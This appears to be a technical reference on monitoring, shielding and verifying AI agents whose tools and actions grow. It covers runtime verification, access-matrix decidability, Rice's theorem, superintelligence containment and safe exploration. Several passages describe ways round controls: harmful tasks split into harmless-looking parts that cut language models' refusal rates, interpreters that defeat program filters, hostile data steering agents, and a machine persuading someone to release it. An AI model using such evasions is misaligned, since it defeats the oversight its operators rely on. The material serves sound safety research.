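The verdict for F delivered is "?" until the delivery and true afterwards. The verdict for G ¬collision is "?" until a collision and false afterwards. A monitor for the collision rule can never confirm that the drone is safe, but it can report a violation.

For some rules the verdict is "?" on every finite trace. An example is the rule that the system must eventually grant every request:

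G (request → F grant)

After any finite trace, the system could still obey the rule by granting all outstanding requests and receiving no more, or break it by receiving another request and never granting it. A monitor therefore cannot tell from a finite trace whether the system will obey the rule. A rule is monitorable if a monitor can reach useful verdicts on it, and this one is not monitorable under any of the definitions that Amjad and colleagues compare.

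If the system must grant each request within five time units, a monitor can report a violation as soon as a request has waited longer. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) gives a general test for rules with deadlines. Engineers rewrite the rule using only "until", "and" and "not", then count how many negations apply to each "until" that has no deadline. If all the counts are odd, a monitor can detect every violation, and if all are even, it can detect every case in which the system has fulfilled the rule. In the request rule without a deadline, the "until" that comes from G has one negation and the one that comes from F has two, so the rule meets neither condition. With the deadline, the "until" from F is no longer counted, so the only remaining count is odd and a monitor can detect every violation.

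For some rules, a verdict can become impossible partway through a run. For example, a system might satisfy a rule either by making *b* true at the second step or by making *a* true infinitely often. If *b* is true at the second step, the verdict is true. If *b* is false then, only the condition on *a* remains, and no finite trace can settle it. Amjad and colleagues therefore distinguish rules for which some finite trace gives a verdict from rules for which a verdict remains possible after any finite trace.

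A monitor can sometimes enforce a rule even when it can never reach a verdict on whether a run satisfies that rule. The rule that every request is eventually granted is an infinite renewal property, because every grant completes a finite trace that obeys it. An edit automaton can hold back each request until a grant follows, and then release both. If the grant never comes, the request never takes effect. This works only if the program can produce the grant while the monitor is still holding the request.

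These verdicts remain valid under some kinds of growth. The definition covers every continuation that the rule's words can describe, not just those the current agent can produce, so earlier verdicts still hold when a new tool is correctly labelled with existing words. This guarantee does not apply to a monitor that also uses a model of the system. In one of Bollig's examples, an error can never follow a certain signal in the model, so once the signal appears, the monitor issues a final verdict that the system is free of errors. If the system later gains an action that can cause an error after the signal, that verdict is wrong.

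Amara and colleagues note that monitors nevertheless suit systems with no known model, including systems that adapt themselves, provided that the monitor can observe the relevant actions. However, their definitions require the set of actions to be finite.

### Known events with unlimited data

Ordinary LTL needs a separate statement for every file, user or process that a rule mentions. First-order rules use variables instead, as in "for every process *p* and file *x*, if *p* has read *x*, then *p* must not send *x*". When a process reads a file, the monitor stores the pair, and it checks later messages against the stored pairs. The rule needs no change when new files appear.

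This also covers some new actors. In Cassar (2018), *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, events contain values such as the identifier of a process and the number it sends. If an agent starts a new process, its messages have a new identifier but the same form, so a rule that applies to every identifier applies to them too. Schneider's automaton for access control works similarly, storing sets of users, objects and access rights and updating them when someone creates a user or grants a right. Such a monitor can enforce the rules for granting rights step by step, although whether a given user could ever get a given right is undecidable in general.

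The monitor may need more memory with every new value. Schneider notes that some safety properties need unlimited storage, but expects practical security policies to need only modest amounts.

LTL modulo theories extends the same idea to conditions on numbers and other data. A formula can contain a condition such as *level* > 93 instead of a plain statement such as *full*. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (2024) uses this logic to compute shields for data with infinitely many possible values.

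*Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of a rule that no shield can enforce. In each round the environment chooses an integer *x*, and then the agent chooses an integer *y*. If *x* is less than 2, the agent's next *y* must be greater than 1. If *x* is 2 or more, the current *y* must be less than *x*. If the environment plays 1 and then 2, the agent's second integer must be both greater than 1 and less than 2, which is impossible. Rodríguez and colleagues developed a method that searches for such sequences to show engineers why they cannot have a shield.

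If the agent could also choose fractions, it could obey the rule by always choosing 1.5. This fits the earlier result that new agent actions with known effects never shrink the winning region. Here the logic can handle fractions because they are more values of *y*, and the conditions on *y* already define what those values mean.

"Boolean abstraction" makes the infinite game finite by replacing each condition with a true-or-false variable. An extra formula records which combinations the agent can produce. The example needs only three environment moves: *x* below 2, equal to 2 and above 2. When *x* equals 2, the agent can satisfy *y* > 1 or *y* < *x*, but not both. *Boolean Abstractions for Realizability Modulo Theories* (2023) proves that an algorithm can always decide whether a system can enforce such a rule, provided that statements of the form "there are values such that, for all other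 values, ..." can also be decided by an algorithm. This condition holds for several common forms of arithmetic.

The guarantee no longer holds when rules relate values at different times, as when a tank's level must be higher than it was one step earlier. *Predictable and Performant Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories via Functional Synthesis* (2024) notes that synthesis is then undecidable in general. For Temporal Stream Logic, a language that expresses such relations, it is undecidable even for safety properties with simple arithmetic. Monitoring such a rule can be much easier than synthesis, which must find a response to every possible future. To check whether the level has risen, a monitor only has to store the previous level.

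Neither first-order rules nor LTL modulo theories can determine what a new kind of event means. A rule about sending file *x* covers files created after the rule was written. But if the agent gains a tool that publishes files on a website, the rule does not cover publishing any file until someone classifies publishing as sending.

### Rules about sets of traces

Some rules cannot be checked one trace at a time, such as information-flow rules, which limit what an observer can deduce about a secret. Suppose one program always prints 0 and another prints a secret digit. If the digit is 0, both programs produce the same trace, but only the second reveals the secret. A monitor that reads only that trace cannot tell the programs apart, because they differ only in what they would have printed for another digit.

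Blocking an action can itself break an information-flow rule. Schneider observes that a set of traces can satisfy such a rule while a subset of it does not. For example, an agent might post messages at random times unrelated to the contents of a secret file. If a monitor blocks these messages whenever the file contains a certain name, every message that appears reveals that the name is absent. The monitor creates this leak only by removing traces, and removing traces can never break a safety property.

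Monitors meant to prevent leaks usually enforce a stricter safety property instead, such as a ban on sending anything after reading the secret. Rewriting the program can be more precise. To hide a file's existence, Hamlen and colleagues propose changing the program so that every directory listing omits the file. A program that would have ignored the file behaves as before, and one that would have reacted to it no longer can. But this covers only the operations that the rewriter changes. If an agent gains a tool that reports free disk space, the missing space could reveal the file, and the rewriter would have to alter that tool's output too.

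## Can the safety of a growing system be decided in advance?

Shields and monitors act during a run. Engineers could instead try to prove beforehand that no sequence of actions will lead to harm. In principle, they can check every state of a system that has finitely many, but a system that creates files, processes or agents may have infinitely many. Computer scientists studied this problem for operating system permissions in the 1970s and found that whether any algorithm can solve it depends largely on what the system can create.

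### How permissions spread

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models a computer system as a set of subjects, objects and rights. A subject is something that acts, typically a process (a running program). An object is something that subjects act on, such as a file. Subjects are also objects, because one process can have rights over another. An access matrix has a row for each subject and a column for each object, and each cell lists the subject's rights to that object.

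Commands change the matrix. Each command checks whether certain rights are present, then performs a fixed series of operations. An operation can add or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. In one example, a process called Sam creates two files, then lets another process, Joe, execute one and read the other:

| | Sam | Joe | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | – | – | own | own |
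| Joe | – | – | execute | read |

The lists of rights and commands never change, but the matrix can grow without limit. The model therefore fits an agent that keeps the same basic actions but introduces new actors.

A command leaks a right if it adds that right to a cell that did not contain it. The question is whether, from a given starting matrix, any sequence of commands can leak a given right. A leak is not always harmful, since Sam also leaks a right by deliberately sharing a file. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trusted subjects from the matrix first, then asking whether the remaining ones could spread the right further. They prove three theorems:

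| Commands in the system | Can an algorithm decide whether a right can leak? |
|---|---|
| Each performs a single operation | Yes |
| No restrictions | No |
| None can create subjects or objects | Yes, but the problem is PSPACE-complete |

Single-operation commands are easier to analyse because none of them can both create a subject and give it a right. Every new subject starts with no rights, so one new subject can stand in for all the others. This limits the length of the shortest sequence that ends in a leak, so an algorithm can try every sequence up to that length.

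### A tape made of subjects

The proof for unrestricted commands uses a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Deciding this is a form of the halting problem, the question of whether a program will ever stop.

Harrison and colleagues represent each cell of a Turing machine's tape by a subject, which owns the subject for the next cell. A subject's rights to itself record the symbol in its cell. The subject for the cell the machine is reading also has a right that records the machine's state, and the last subject has a right called *end*.

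Suppose the machine is in state *q* and reads the symbol X. Its rules tell it to write Y, switch to state *p* and move right. If it is at the last cell, the following command extends the tape (slightly condensed here):

```
command D(s, s′)
if end, q and X are in cell (s, s)
then
    delete end, q and X from (s, s)
    enter Y into (s, s)
    create subject s′
    enter blank, p and end into (s′, s′)
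    enter own into (s, s′)
```

At most one command applies at each step, so the matrix follows the machine exactly. The right that stands for the final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always decide whether a right leaks would therefore solve the halting problem.

The leak question can also be undecidable for an individual system. If the system's commands simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, no algorithm can answer the question for all of its starting matrices. If the commands cannot create new rows or columns, the simulated tape cannot grow, so there are only finitely many matrices to search.

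Harrison and colleagues point out that their result still allows a proof for a particular system and starting matrix, or an algorithm for a restricted class of systems. But they consider single-operation systems, the class they could handle, too limited to be realistic.

### Corrections to the proofs

In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found errors in the original paper that textbooks had repeated. The proof for single-operation systems ignores commands that delete rights, on the grounds that commands can only check whether a right is present, not absent. Tripunitara and Li give a counterexample with one subject, which has the right *r* to itself, and two commands, one that removes *r* and one that adds it. Adding *r* at the start leaks nothing, because the subject already has it, but removing *r* and then adding it back counts as a leak.

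Their corrected proof shows that the problem is still decidable, but with a higher limit on the length of the shortest leak. For four rights, two subjects and four objects, the limit rises from 61 commands to 116.

Harrison and colleagues also considered the narrower question of whether a right to one particular object can leak, and tried to convert it into the general question. The conversion fails in several cases, for example if a program deletes a configuration file and later recreates it. Tripunitara and Li prove in a different way that the narrower question is undecidable too. They also fix a small gap in the main proof, which does not cover machines that start in their final state.

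They doubt that regaining a lost right should count as a leak. Under their alternative, "simple safety", a system is unsafe only if a right can appear in a cell that lacked it at the start. The original proof for single-operation systems is correct under this definition, but the general problem remains undecidable.

### Restricting what can create what

Limiting each command to a single operation makes creation almost useless, as Sandhu (1992) explains in *The Typed Access Matrix Model*, because nothing links a new subject to its creator. Banning deletion instead still leaves the leak question undecidable when commands can check two cells at a time.

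Sandhu instead gives every subject and object a permanent type when it is created. An arrow runs from type A to type B if a command lets something of type A take part in creating something of type B. If the arrows never form a cycle and no command deletes anything, an algorithm can decide whether a right can spread.

Adapting one of Sandhu's abstract examples to agents shows how the method works. Suppose a system starts with a planner and one worker. The planner can create workers, and the planner and a worker can together create a report. The algorithm creates one new worker, then one report for each of the two workers. It then repeatedly applies the commands that create no entities, until no new right appears. Any further worker would have the same type and parent as the new one, so it could not obtain rights that the new one cannot. These five entities therefore represent every system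 that could grow from the original two, however many workers the planner creates.

The method does not work if workers can create workers without restriction, because the chain of workers could then serve as the endless tape of a Turing machine. OpenSage sub-agents can create further sub-agents in this way. Engineers could avoid the cycle by giving each generation its own type, which limits the number of generations. They could instead ensure that no child is more powerful than its parent. Sandhu states that a suitable version of this condition keeps the problem decidable even when members of a type can create more members of that type.

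Despite its ban on deletion, the model can cover systems with deletions that someone can reverse, because a worst-case analysis can ignore them. For example, an owner who withdraws access could grant it again. But the model does not cover permissions that expire after a fixed number of uses.

The calculation can still be slow because the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case quickly. If each command involves at most three subjects or objects, the time grows only polynomially with the size of the starting matrix.

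### Actions that can run any program

Every command in an access matrix has known effects, but the effects of an agent's command "run this script" depend on the script. The list of actions can therefore stay the same while the agent gains the ability to do almost anything a computer can do.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what anyone can determine about such scripts in advance. It concerns properties that depend only on which outputs a program produces for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

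For example, suppose an algorithm could decide whether any given program ever outputs the word "delete". For any program T and input I, one could write a new program that runs T on I without displaying anything and then outputs "delete". The new program outputs the word if and only if T stops, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem. The same argument shows that no algorithm can decide whether any given program ever deletes a file, if the new program deletes a file instead of outputting the word. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, which are easy to check.

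Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, apply this to agents that run code. A list of forbidden programs fails because every program has infinitely many equivalents, which anyone can produce by adding instructions that never run. A list of permitted programs fails if it includes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, because the agent can pass a harmful program to the interpreter as data. Franco and Gershenson prove that no filter can block every program equivalent to a given dangerous one and also allow all the others. A filter can still be safe if it blocks more than it needs to, as default deny does.

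Real computers have limited memory, and engineers can set time limits, so the problem is decidable in some cases. If an agent has a limited context and all its tools must finish within a set time, it eventually stops or starts repeating itself. A simulation can then establish whether it ever makes a request from a list that an algorithm can check. But Franco and Gershenson prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete. Melo, Máximo and colleagues note in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) that even one megabit of memory has 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible states.

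### Checking code or watching system calls

A tool that checks code before it runs has to consider every possible run. By Rice's theorem, it must sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer. To avoid approving harmful programs, engineers can have the tool reject every program it cannot prove harmless. Such a tool might reject any script that assembles new commands while running, even though many such scripts are safe.

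A monitor in the operating system can instead watch system calls, a program's requests to open a file, start a process or send data. A program normally needs a system call to affect anything outside its own memory. The monitor can therefore protect a file by waiting for a call that would delete it and refusing that call, the same way Hamlen and colleagues describe protecting a disk's boot sector.

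However, system calls do not reveal a program's purpose. A backup program and ransomware may both read each file, write an encrypted copy and delete the original, but they differ in who holds the key. A program can also encrypt data in its own memory before sending it, so the monitor detects an address and a number of bytes, but not whether the bytes contain a holiday photo or a customer database. A rule against sharing customer data therefore needs higher-level information, such as which files the program has read.

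Splitting a task into small steps can hide its purpose at higher levels too. Franco and Gershenson cite an experiment by Kothamasu and colleagues in which language models refused 88.3% to 96.4% of complete harmful tasks. When the researchers split the tasks into parts that looked harmless and gave them to the models in separate sessions, the refusal rate fell to between 5.5% and 16.6%.

### The argument that containment is impossible

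In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) use the halting problem to argue that nobody could reliably contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human. They imagine a procedure, Harm(R, D), that decides whether running program R on data D would harm humans. A second procedure, Control(R, D), allows the run only if Harm returns "no".

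To show that Harm cannot exist, they construct this program:

```
HaltHarm(T, I)
    run T on input I
    HarmHumans()
```

Running T is harmless in itself because T is isolated from the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms humans if and only if T stops, so a correct Harm procedure would solve the halting problem. To apply this result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the superintelligence can run any program and that its language includes an explicit operation that harms humans.

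*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that engineers need to understand particular programs, not every possible one. For example, a program that only prints "I am not dangerous" is entirely predictable. Engineers have also proved properties of much larger programs, including an operating system. The response adds that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, but acknowledges that even such a system may be hard to predict in practice.

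Alfonseca and colleagues rejected limiting the machine to a restricted class of programs because, they argue, a machine able to help with epidemics or poverty needs an unrestricted programming language and information about the whole world. This does not follow from their theorem, since engineers can prove things about particular programs written in unrestricted languages. But a ban on arbitrary programs would make agents like Live-SWE-agent less capable, since it solved more tasks when it could write its own tools. Restricting what the programs can access would limit such agents less. A script with no network access can still perform any calculation but cannot send a message, provided the operating system enforces the restriction correctly.

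In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) argues that the undecidability of containment remains unproven, because Rice's theorem does not apply to properties that depend on how a program computes its output. Containment may be such a property. For example, a program could write a secret into its memory, where someone might read it, and erase it before giving a harmless answer. However, the HaltHarm construction does not need Rice's theorem. A program that runs T in a form that never contains the secret, and then writes the secret into memory, leaks it if and only if T stops. Fox also expects containment to be undecidable, but for other reasons, such as the possibility that a machine might persuade someone to release it.

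In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose building AI systems from parts with proven properties and requiring the systems always to stop. They also suggest checking each output as it appears and replacing any that fail, much as a post-shield does. This check requires a correct definition of an acceptable output. Their 2024 preprint adds that an agent which calls a model repeatedly may run forever even if each call ends, so they recommend limiting the number of steps.

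A proof about one version of a system may not apply to the next. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a self-modifying program will keep a given property after its next change. This result limits proofs about the agent's own program, but not a shield's safety proof, which does not depend on how the agent chooses its actions.

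A shield can prevent the harm in HaltHarm even where prediction fails. It can let T run for any length of time and block HarmHumans() if the program gets that far, so nobody needs to know in advance whether it will. Alfonseca and colleagues' Control procedure cannot do this, because it must allow or forbid the whole run before it starts.

Franco and Gershenson construct an agent that runs a predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction. Waiting for the agent's actual choice also defeats this strategy.

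A shield that can block a sensitive action does not need to predict whether the agent will take it. Some claims about current agents do not account for this. For example, *SoK* (2025), a survey of authorisation for language-model agents, equates that prediction with the halting problem and concludes that nobody can quantify the risk in advance. The shield may still fail because, as the survey also notes, hostile data can lead an agent to misuse actions it has permission to take.

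### When a shield still has to predict

A shield can wait until a harmful event is about to happen only if it can block the event itself. Otherwise, it must intervene at the last controllable action before the harm becomes unavoidable, which requires information about what could follow that action.

| Harm | Last action the shield can block | What the shield needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| A script deletes a protected file | The delete call | Which file the call names |
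| The small tank overflows | The agent's move before the inflow | The largest possible inflow |
| A program does damage on an outside server | The upload | What the program will do on the server |
| An untrusted user obtains a right | Granting the right to someone the shield does not control | Whether that person could pass it on |

For the tank, engineers can make the prediction by computing the winning region, because the model is finite. For the upload, Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program. Harrison and colleagues proved that the question about passing on rights is undecidable in general, but an algorithm can answer it under Sandhu's restrictions.

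Engineers can still make uploads safe by giving up some usefulness. They can block all program uploads, or admit only programs that come with a formal proof of safety. Checking such a proof can be quick, but as Gumbau Mezquita notes, the agent then cannot run safe programs whose proofs are too complex. If engineers control the outside server, they can put a shield there to block the damaging call.

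## What must safe exploration know about an untried action?

A shield sometimes has to predict what an action will do, but the agent has no experience with a new action. Safe exploration methods base the prediction on evidence from actions the agent has already tried. The prediction is sound only if something limits how much the new action can differ from those.

### Certifying an action from its neighbours

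*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, an algorithm for problems such as choosing electrical stimuli for patients with spinal injuries. Each action *a* has an unknown value f(a), which measures how well it works, and the action is unsafe if f(a) is below a threshold *h*. Each time the agent tries an action, it gets a noisy measurement of that action's value.

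The agent starts from a "seed", a set of actions that its designers know to be safe. It also relies on a smoothness assumption called Lipschitz continuity, under which f changes by at most *L* per unit of distance between actions. The agent may then certify an untried action *a* if some certified action a′ satisfies

l(a′) − L · d(a, a′) ≥ h

Here l(a′) is a lower bound on the value of a′, based on the measurements so far, and d(a, a′) is the distance between the two actions. The left side is the worst value that *a* could have. If the lower bound is 0.8, the threshold is 0.2 and *L* is 1, the agent can certify every action within 0.6 of a′.

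| Distance from the certified action | Worst possible value | Certified? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | No |
| Unknown | No limit | No |

Suppose the agent now tries the action at distance 0.6 and finds that its value is at least 0.5. It can then also certify every action within 0.3 of that one, so the certified set grows outwards step by step. But if the true *L* is 2, the action at distance 0.6 could have had a value of −0.4, and the agent would have found out only by trying it.

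The lower bounds come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value of every action with a margin of error. The margin is small near actions the agent has measured and grows with distance from them. SafeOpt considers certified actions that might be the best or whose measurement might enlarge the certified set, and tries the one with the most uncertain value.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe action during a run. Designers choose δ, but they must also supply *L* and a bound on how complex f can be. The algorithm can do without *L* by certifying an action whenever the Gaussian process's lower bound for that action is above *h*. This still requires a measure of similarity between actions, which determines how much a measurement of one action affects the model's predictions for another.

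The researchers tested SafeOpt on film ratings and on recorded muscle responses of rats with spinal injuries. In the film test, a recommendation was unsafe if the user had rated the film below the average of all ratings. SafeOpt very rarely made an unsafe recommendation, while a standard algorithm without the safety rule soon made one. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies the same method to a drone controller's settings, with one known safe setting as the seed.

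### Where certification stops

Controller settings and electrode positions are numbers, so engineers can measure the distance between them. A pump that adds 1.1 units per step is close to one that adds 1. But there is no obvious distance between a tool that reads files and a tool that sends emails. If nobody can put an upper bound on that distance, the rule puts no limit on how bad the new tool could be, so the agent can't certify it and the tool stays blocked, as it would under default deny.

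An arbitrary measure of distance between actions is worse than none, because it can place a dangerous action close to a safe one. The names "delete_note" and "delete_node" differ by one letter, but the first command might remove a memo and the second a server. A distance is useful only if actions that are close together are similarly safe, so choosing one already requires some knowledge of what the new tool does.

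Even with a correct distance, the agent cannot reach some safe actions. Suppose a dial's safety value falls steadily from 0.8 at position 0 to 0.1 at position 1, then rises to 0.9 at position 2. (This example is original to this reference.) With a threshold of *h* = 0.2, *L* = 1 and perfect measurements, an agent that starts at 0 can certify positions up to 0.6, then 0.78, then about 0.83. The steps shrink as the value approaches the threshold, and the certified range never passes 0.86, where the dial becomes unsafe, so the agent never reaches the best setting, position 2.

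A larger step could not cross the gap, because under the smoothness assumption the range that the rule certifies excludes every unsafe action. The agent would need a second seed on the far side. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt's result only with the best action it could reach from its seed and point out that no algorithm with the same information could certify more.

### Reaching a state and getting back

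SafeOpt also assumes that the agent can choose any certified action at any time. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) notes that decisions in this setting do not change the state, which allows simpler algorithms and stronger guarantees. A robot, however, has to travel to a place before testing it and may not be able to leave again.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended the method to such cases. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, lets the agent enter a new state only if the smoothness rule certifies it, the agent can reach it in one step from the existing safe set, and a path through certified states leads back to that set. With high probability, the agent never visits an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy.

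The researchers tested SafeMDP in a simulation of a Mars rover, using real terrain data for a 120-by-70-metre area. The rover could move one metre in any of four directions but might be damaged by trying to climb a slope steeper than 30 degrees. The area included a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater. A version without the return condition soon got stuck, and a version without the safety condition attempted an unsafe climb. However, the researchers used narrower margins of error than their theorem requires, so the test supports the method more than the exact guarantee.

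SafeMDP also requires a model of where every action leads in advance, and learns only which places are safe. The rover's model, for example, specifies that "north" leads one metre north if the climb succeeds. Often, nobody knows enough about a new tool to specify where using it will lead.

### From single actions to whole strategies

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, drop the requirement of a known map. Their algorithm learns how the environment responds to actions and certifies whole strategies instead of single actions. Each strategy has an expected cost per episode, such as the average number of collisions, which must stay within a budget *b*. The agent may certify a strategy π if some certified strategy π′ satisfies

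P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ b

P(π′) is the expected cost of π′ under the worst model of the environment that still fits the data. D(π, π′) is an upper bound on how much higher the expected cost of π could be, given how much its actions differ from those of π′. The rule has the same form as SafeOpt's, but uses an upper bound on cost instead of a lower bound on value.

The distance D is very conservative because a small change in one action can alter everything that follows. In an example constructed for this report, an episode has 10 steps with a maximum cost of 1 per step, and the smoothness constants and the noise level are all 1. If two strategies differ by 0.001 at every step, D is 0.11. If they differ by 0.1, D is 11, which exceeds the episode's maximum possible cost of 10. The agent can therefore certify only strategies that are very close to familiar ones.

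Under ActSafe's theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The theorem requires a safe seed strategy, smooth costs and dynamics, random noise of a known form, and a bound on the complexity of the dynamics. As in *ProSh*, the guarantee covers only the expected cost, so the actual cost of a single episode can exceed the budget.

In the first experiments, which stayed close to the theory, the agent had to swing up a pendulum or balance a pole on a cart. ActSafe incurred no safety costs during learning, while a version that ignored the model's uncertainty did. Avoiding these costs somewhat reduced ActSafe's reward.

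The second group of experiments used Safety-Gym, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, with camera images as input. As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with several neural networks and treated disagreement among them as uncertainty. ActSafe violated the limits much less than the competing algorithms. But each agent first practised for 200,000 steps with no penalty for unsafe behaviour, because an untrained network has no information about danger. In three harder tasks with rare rewards, ActSafe exceeded its limit only once. These results are evidence of lower risk, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover them because the neural networks lack the proven margins of error it requires.

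Later methods rely more on a safe way out. One, which Prajapat and colleagues published in 2025, plans ahead so that the agent can always return to a safe state. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give the agent a cautious fallback strategy, which might come from a simulator or from old data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets the agent take an action *a* in state *s* only if

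cost so far + Q(s, a) < b

Q(s, a) is a cautious estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the fallback strategy, including a penalty for every step whose outcome the model cannot predict well. The full version also discounts later costs. Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has used 4. An action with a predicted cost of 3 and a penalty of 2 passes, because the total is 9. A less familiar action with the same predicted cost but a penalty of 5 brings the total to 12, so the agent uses the fallback strategy instead.

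The agent can still try risky behaviour inside its learned model, where simulated runs end as soon as the fallback would take over, so it learns to look for strategies that outperform the fallback without triggering it. Wendl and colleagues prove that, under assumptions similar to ActSafe's, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode with high probability. They also bound the total reward lost during learning, whereas ActSafe may perform badly while it explores. In tests on the Safety-Gym and RWRL benchmarks and on a real robot, SOOPER was safer than competing methods and earned more reward.

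Both algorithms describe every action by a fixed list of numbers, such as the force of each motor. An untried combination of forces can be described by new values in that list, and the model can estimate the uncertainty of the result. But the list can't describe the use of a newly fitted gripper until someone adds an entry for it, and the old data contain no information about that entry.

### Features in place of distance

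An agent can certify actions far from anything it has tried if it knows which features make an action costly. Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, assume that an action's cost is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. The cost must stay below a limit τ at every step, instead of on average over an episode. In each state, the agent knows one safe action and its cost. It may take another action if

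estimated cost + margin of error ≤ τ

Suppose the cost of using a software tool depends on how many megabytes it sends and how many files it changes. From other tools, the agent has learned weights of 0.1 per megabyte and 0.05 per file. A new tool that sends 2 megabytes and changes 4 files has an estimated cost of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. If the limit is 0.5 and the margin of error is 0.05, the agent can certify the tool before its first use. (The example is original to this reference.)

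If the new tool also starts other programs, which no earlier tool did, the agent has no data on the weight of that feature. The margin of error is therefore large, so the agent rejects the tool. But if nobody listed starting programs as a feature, the calculation ignores it, and the agent may certify a dangerous tool with a misleadingly small margin of error.

Learning the weights safely can also be impossible. Amani and colleagues give an example with two safe actions that share no features. The agent knows only that the second is safe, and trying it reveals nothing about the first, which would earn more reward. The agent therefore plays the second action forever. To prevent this, they assume that every blend of the known safe action and any other action is also available, a condition called star-convexity. The agent can then add a little of the unfamiliar action, measure the effect on safety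 and add more. This assumption is realistic for a valve, which can open partway, but not for discrete actions such as sending an email.

Their second algorithm avoids the assumption by choosing at random, for example by taking the unfamiliar action 1% of the time. But its guarantee limits only the average cost over the random choice, so the agent may sometimes take an action that exceeds the limit. The first algorithm, which does not randomise, never violated the limit in 10,000 simulated episodes. A standard algorithm that only received lower rewards for costly actions did violate it.

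*Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) corrects an error in the earlier proof of the limit on lost reward. That proof used a result for agents with a fixed set of actions, but the set of certified actions changes with the data. A slightly different estimate of the weights can admit or exclude an action and so greatly change the reward the agent expects.

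It also covers some cases where blends are not available. A car at a junction can wait for oncoming traffic or accelerate ahead of it, but anything in between would cause a collision. The new algorithm first tries small variations on the known safe action in every direction to learn the weights of all the features. Because the model is linear, those weights apply everywhere, so the algorithm can then certify actions on the other side of the gap, which SafeOpt's rule could not do on the dial. With high probability the algorithm never violates the limit, but it needs the small variations to exist, so it would not help with tools that are either on or off.

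These methods treat each step separately, so they assume that no safe action leads to a state without safe actions. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) remove this assumption in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*. Like the algorithm that computes a winning region, theirs works backwards from the end of the episode and permits only actions whose possible next states all look safe.

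To explore safely, the agent must know in advance which states could follow each action, though not how likely they are. Shi and colleagues argue that without this knowledge no safe algorithm can learn to perform well. If the agent wrongly believes that an action could lead to an unsafe state, it never tries the action and may miss the best strategy. If it overlooks a possible unsafe state, it may end up there. A shield needs the same set of possible next states, Post(s, a), to classify a new action, so learning from experience does not remove that requirement here.

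### One space for present and future actions

The methods described so far explore a set of actions that designers fix at the start. In *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set*, Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020) study agents that receive new actions during their lifetime, such as a recommendation system whose catalogue keeps growing. In their model, the "lifelong Markov decision process", the states and rewards stay the same while new batches of actions arrive between episodes.

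They assume that all present and future actions are points in a single vector space. A tutorial video's position might reflect its topic, difficulty and length. The agent sees only a list of separate actions and doesn't know their positions. The model also assumes that nearby actions have similar effects:

‖P(·|s, e) − P(·|s, e′)‖<sub>1</sub> ≤ ρ‖e − e′‖<sub>1</sub>

Here *e* and e′ are the positions of two actions, and P(·|s, e) gives the probability of each next state. The left side adds up the differences between the two actions' probabilities. The constant ρ limits how quickly an action's effects can change with its position.

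Their first theorem compares the best strategy that uses the available actions with the best one that could use every action in the space. The difference in total reward is at most

γρε<sub>k</sub>R<sub>max</sub> / (1 − γ)<sup>2</sup>

where ε<sub>k</sub> measures the gaps between neighbouring actions after the *k*-th addition, R<sub>max</sub> is the largest reward per step, and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9 and both ρ and R<sub>max</sub> are 1, gaps of 0.1 allow a loss of up to 9, and gaps of 0.01 a loss of up to 0.9. If new actions keep arriving from every part of the space, the loss shrinks towards zero. An agent can therefore benefit from building on its old strategy instead of starting again after each addition.

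The LAICA algorithm divides the strategy into two parts. The first chooses a point in a learned version of the action space, and the second converts that point into one of the available actions. When new actions arrive, LAICA extends and retrains only the second part, using records of which action led from one state to another. Actions with similar effects end up close together in the learned space. LAICA then improves the first part by ordinary reinforcement learning.

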